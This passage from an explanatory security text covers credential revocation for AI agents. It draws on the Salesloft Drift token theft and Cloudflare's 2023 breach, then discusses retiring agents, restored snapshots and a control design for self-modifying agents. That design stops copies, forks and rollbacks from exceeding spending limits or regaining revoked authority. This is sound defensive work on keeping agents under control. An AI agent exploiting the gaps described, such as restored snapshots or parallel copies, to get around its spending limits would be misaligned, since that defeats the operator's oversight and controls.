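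The dates below come from Salesloft's *Trust Center* and from *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, an analysis by Google security researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | The attacker reads Salesloft's code on GitHub, adds a guest user and sets up automated jobs |
| Later, on an unpublished date | The attacker enters Drift's Amazon cloud environment and takes customers' tokens |
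| August 8 to at least August 18 | The attacker uses the tokens to export data from Salesforce |
| August 9 | The attacker uses other Drift tokens to read email in a few Google accounts |
| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's Salesforce tokens, and Salesloft asks customers to reconnect |
| August 28 | Google confirms the theft of the email tokens and advises customers to treat every Drift token as possibly stolen |
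| September 5 | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| September 16 | Drift returns |

The mass revocation came 12 days after the first known use of the tokens and two days after the last known use in Salesforce. It probably prevented further theft, but many customers had already lost their data.

The revocation also covered too little. Salesloft at first believed that only customers who used Salesforce were affected, and eight days passed before Google confirmed that the attacker had other tokens. Google then revoked the email tokens, about 19 days after the attacker used them. Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys. Salesloft couldn't revoke those keys, so customers had to do it themselves at each service, and Salesloft was still reminding them when it took Drift offline.

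Customers reconnected to a system that Salesloft hadn't yet secured. Salesloft asked them to reconnect on August 20, 16 days before it took Drift offline. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, dates the intrusion from March 22 to September 5. Salesforce reduced the exposure by disabling its own connection to Drift during the investigation. The replacement tokens were at risk, but neither Salesloft nor Larsen and colleagues report that the attacker stole any. Salesloft later replaced the central keys behind its OAuth connections, which invalidated all the affected tokens.

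The first notice gave customers little reason to investigate. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that it asked them to reconnect but didn't say that anyone had stolen tokens. A customer who followed the instructions would have replaced the token without searching the exposed data for other credentials. According to Larsen and colleagues, the attacker searched the exported records for passwords, Amazon keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service.

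Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was among the customers. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the attacker copied the text of its support cases on August 17 in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the export job. Cloudflare's staff reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. Salesforce and Salesloft notified the company on August 23, and it began its own full investigation two days later. It searched the stolen text and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them, but the attacker had held them for at least eight days.

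Cloudflare disconnected every outside service from Salesforce, then reconnected them one at a time with new secrets, which it now replaces every week. This would make a stolen token useless within seven days, but it's unclear whether it would have stopped the attack, because Salesloft gives no exact date for the theft. An attacker who still had access to Drift's systems could also have taken each week's replacement.

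### The four credentials that Cloudflare missed

An incomplete rotation had harmed Cloudflare two years earlier. In October 2023, an attacker broke into Okta, whose login products Cloudflare used, and obtained a set of Cloudflare's credentials. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas report in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that the company meant to replace all of these credentials, which numbered in the thousands, but left one token and three service accounts unchanged because it wrongly believed that nobody used them.

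The attacker began trying the credentials on November 14, almost four weeks after the Okta breach. The attacker used the token and one of the accounts to get into Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug tracker, where that account had administrator rights. On November 16, the attacker used the stolen account to create a new one that looked like an ordinary employee's, in case Cloudflare removed the stolen one. On November 22, the attacker installed a program for controlling the server remotely.

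An automatic alert finally went off on November 23, after the attacker added the stolen account to a group of administrators.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| November 23, 16:00 | The alert reaches the security team |
| 16:12 | Staff begin to investigate |
| 16:35 | They deactivate the stolen account |
| 17:23 | They find and deactivate the account that the attacker created |
| 21:31 | They block the attacker's known network addresses |
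| November 24, 10:44 | Last known activity by the attacker |
| 11:59 | Staff remove the remote-control program |

Cloudflare revoked the stolen account within 35 minutes of the alert, but the attacker remained active for another 18 hours. The attacker had also created a new account, which that revocation didn't affect, and the attacker's program remained on the server after both accounts were revoked. The procedure therefore continues with a search for further credentials and a rebuild.

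Separation worked better than the rotation had. One of the missed accounts gave access to an Amazon environment with no customer data and no connection to Cloudflare's main network. The attacker tried and failed to get into many other systems, which the company attributes to its access controls and its use of physical security keys. The attacker did view 120 of its 11,904 code repositories and prepared 76 for download. Cloudflare couldn't establish whether those 76 had left the server, so it assumed they had and replaced the secrets inside them, even though those were encrypted.

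Afterwards the company replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems and reinstalled the software on every machine in its global network. This was its highest priority for over a month. Prince and colleagues judge that the damage was very limited, so most of this work went into making sure that nothing remained of the intrusion.

Believing that a credential is unused is a reason to revoke it. In the rule for deciding whether to revoke, the harm from a false alarm is the outage, and revoking an unused key causes none. Cloudflare was wrong to think the four credentials were unused, so revoking them would have produced errors that showed who was using them. If it had been right, revoking them would have disrupted almost nothing.

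Even a careful team can miss a few credentials. If it handles 99.9% of them correctly, it will still miss about five out of 5,000. A company therefore needs a check that doesn't depend on anyone's memory, such as getting a list from each service of credentials that were created before the breach and still work.

The attacker also read Cloudflare's tickets about replacing secrets and about its response to the Okta breach. NIST wants recovery plans to be easily accessible, but they shouldn't be accessible with the credentials they are meant to replace. The purchasing company could keep a printed copy of its plan and track incidents in a system that none of its agents can read.

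### Retiring an agent

An agent may also need to be retired even if it was never compromised. The purchasing company may switch to a new agent, or the employee who set up the old one may leave. If nobody shuts the old agent down, its keys become the orphaned credentials that NIST warned about.

Each agent therefore needs a named owner and a second person who takes over if the owner leaves. The company should treat an agent without an owner as due for retirement. To retire the purchasing agent, the company stops new work, finishes or transfers pending jobs, revokes every credential, and destroys or archives each key according to its purpose. It also closes the agent's accounts at suppliers and removes any forwarding rules from the mailbox. It should keep the agent's inventory entry, marked as retired, so that anyone who later finds an old key can tell what it was for.

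Replacing a key is harder when several agents share it. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* warns that a leak then exposes all of them until the owner has replaced the key in each one. Retiring one agent is also harder, because the company can't revoke the shared key without breaking the others.

Many services record when a key was last used, but a key that has been idle for 60 days may still be needed for a quarterly tax report. The company can suspend an idle key and wait through one full cycle of the work it might serve before revoking it. If something breaks, staff can restore the key in minutes and add its purpose to the inventory. After a breach, the company should revoke idle keys immediately because there is no time to wait.

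AWS advises against reviewing agents' access only once a year, as many companies do for employees, because an agent's permissions can change much faster as developers add tools and prompts. According to AWS, these permissions grow because whenever an agent gets an "access denied" error, someone grants the missing permission without asking whether the agent should have needed it. Reviewers then have trouble telling a permission nobody uses from one that a developer is saving for a planned feature. Recording a reason and an end date with each permission would make this easier.

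### Copies and restored snapshots

Even a properly retired agent can come back if someone restores it from a snapshot, a complete copy of a running system. Companies routinely save snapshots so that they can return to an earlier state after a failure. A snapshot of the purchasing agent includes its code and memory, and possibly its credentials and spending total.

Suppose the company saves a snapshot at 9:00, before the agent has paid any invoices. By noon, the agent has spent $4,000 of its $5,000 daily limit. It then crashes, and someone restores the snapshot. If the agent keeps its own count of spending, the restore resets that count to zero, and the agent can spend another $5,000, for a total of $9,000 that day. If someone starts two copies from the snapshot, each copy can spend $5,000.

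*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines this problem for agents that rewrite their own code. Such an agent may test a new version of itself, keep several versions running or return to an older one. A system that checks each version separately can approve all of them and still let them exceed the overall limit together, as when two sub-agents each get their parent's full budget.

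They separate an agent's code from its authority, because the same code can run twice or return after the company has retired it. Each running version, or generation, gets its own number, and a record outside the agent lists what each one may do. The design has a rule for each kind of change:

| Change | What the outside record does |
|---|---|
| A new version replaces the old one | Disables the old version and activates the new one in a single operation |
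| One version splits into several | Disables the original and divides its remaining authority among the successors |
| Someone restores an old version | Gives it a new number and a new permission, while money already spent stays spent |
| The company revokes a version | Cuts off all of its descendants, including those that are offline and return later |

Activating the new version and disabling the old one in a single operation matters if the system crashes during a replacement. If the record activated the new version first, a crash before it disabled the old one would leave both able to pay. Scheduled rotation deliberately lets two keys work at once, but in that case the payment service can count payments from both keys against one agent's limit.

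A descendant of a revoked version can continue only if it gets a new permission from a source that doesn't depend on the revoked version. Emergency key rotation applies the same principle by requiring a channel that the old key can't authenticate.

Zhu and Wang prove that these rules prevent old authority from returning, provided that every action passes through the outside check and the record never reverts to an earlier state. Their prototype made the expected decision in all 32 test cases, each run in two ways, and passed 16 tests that simulated a crash. They also connected it to two existing agents that can change themselves. But the prototype doesn't check signatures or verify who is calling it, so a real deployment would have to add these key-based checks.

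The assumption that the record never goes backward is easy to break by accident. If the payment service fails on Wednesday and its staff restore Tuesday's backup, the service may lose every revocation made since that backup and accept a stolen key again. After restoring any verifier, the company should send all current revocations to it before it accepts requests.

The purchasing company can use these rules even if its agent doesn't rewrite itself. It can keep spending totals at the payment service, leave credentials out of snapshots, and make every restored agent request new credentials from the issuer. The issuer should refuse any agent that the inventory lists as retired.

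### Rehearsing the recovery

A recovery plan that nobody has tried will probably contain a wrong phone number or leave out a key. The company can rehearse the plan on a copy of the purchasing agent that uses invented data. One person plays the attacker and secretly puts an extra API key in the test mailbox and registers an unknown public key. The rest of the team gets an alert and follows the plan until the copy is working again with new keys.

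Someone should time each part, because delays at different points cause different kinds of harm:

| Interval | What a delay costs |
|---|---|
| From the alert to the decision to revoke | Further theft with the stolen key |
| From the decision until the last verifier refuses the key | Further theft with the stolen key |
| From the decision until the list of other credentials is complete | Theft with credentials that nobody has revoked yet |
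| From revocation until the rebuilt agent works with new keys | A longer outage |
| From revocation until someone has checked every payment | A smaller chance of recalling the money |

Cloudflare took 35 minutes from the alert to the first deactivation, on a US public holiday, which gives a rough standard for the first two intervals combined. Automatic suspension of a payment key should be much faster. The team should also count how many of the hidden credentials it found, since finishing quickly is of little use if one of them still works.

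Some faults appear only in the real system, so every few months the company could rotate one production key without an overlap, at a quiet hour and with staff ready to restore service. Any program that then fails was using the key but was missing from the inventory. To estimate how long replacing the root would take, the directors could time the installation of a test root on one verifier and multiply by the number of verifiers. At least one rehearsal should take place without the person who wrote the plan.

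Practicing recovery also changes when it makes sense to revoke a key. The payment key's break-even probability of 5.7% was based on an outage that costs $300. If rehearsals shorten the recovery so that an outage costs $100, the break-even probability falls to about 2%, and the team can revoke the key on much weaker evidence.
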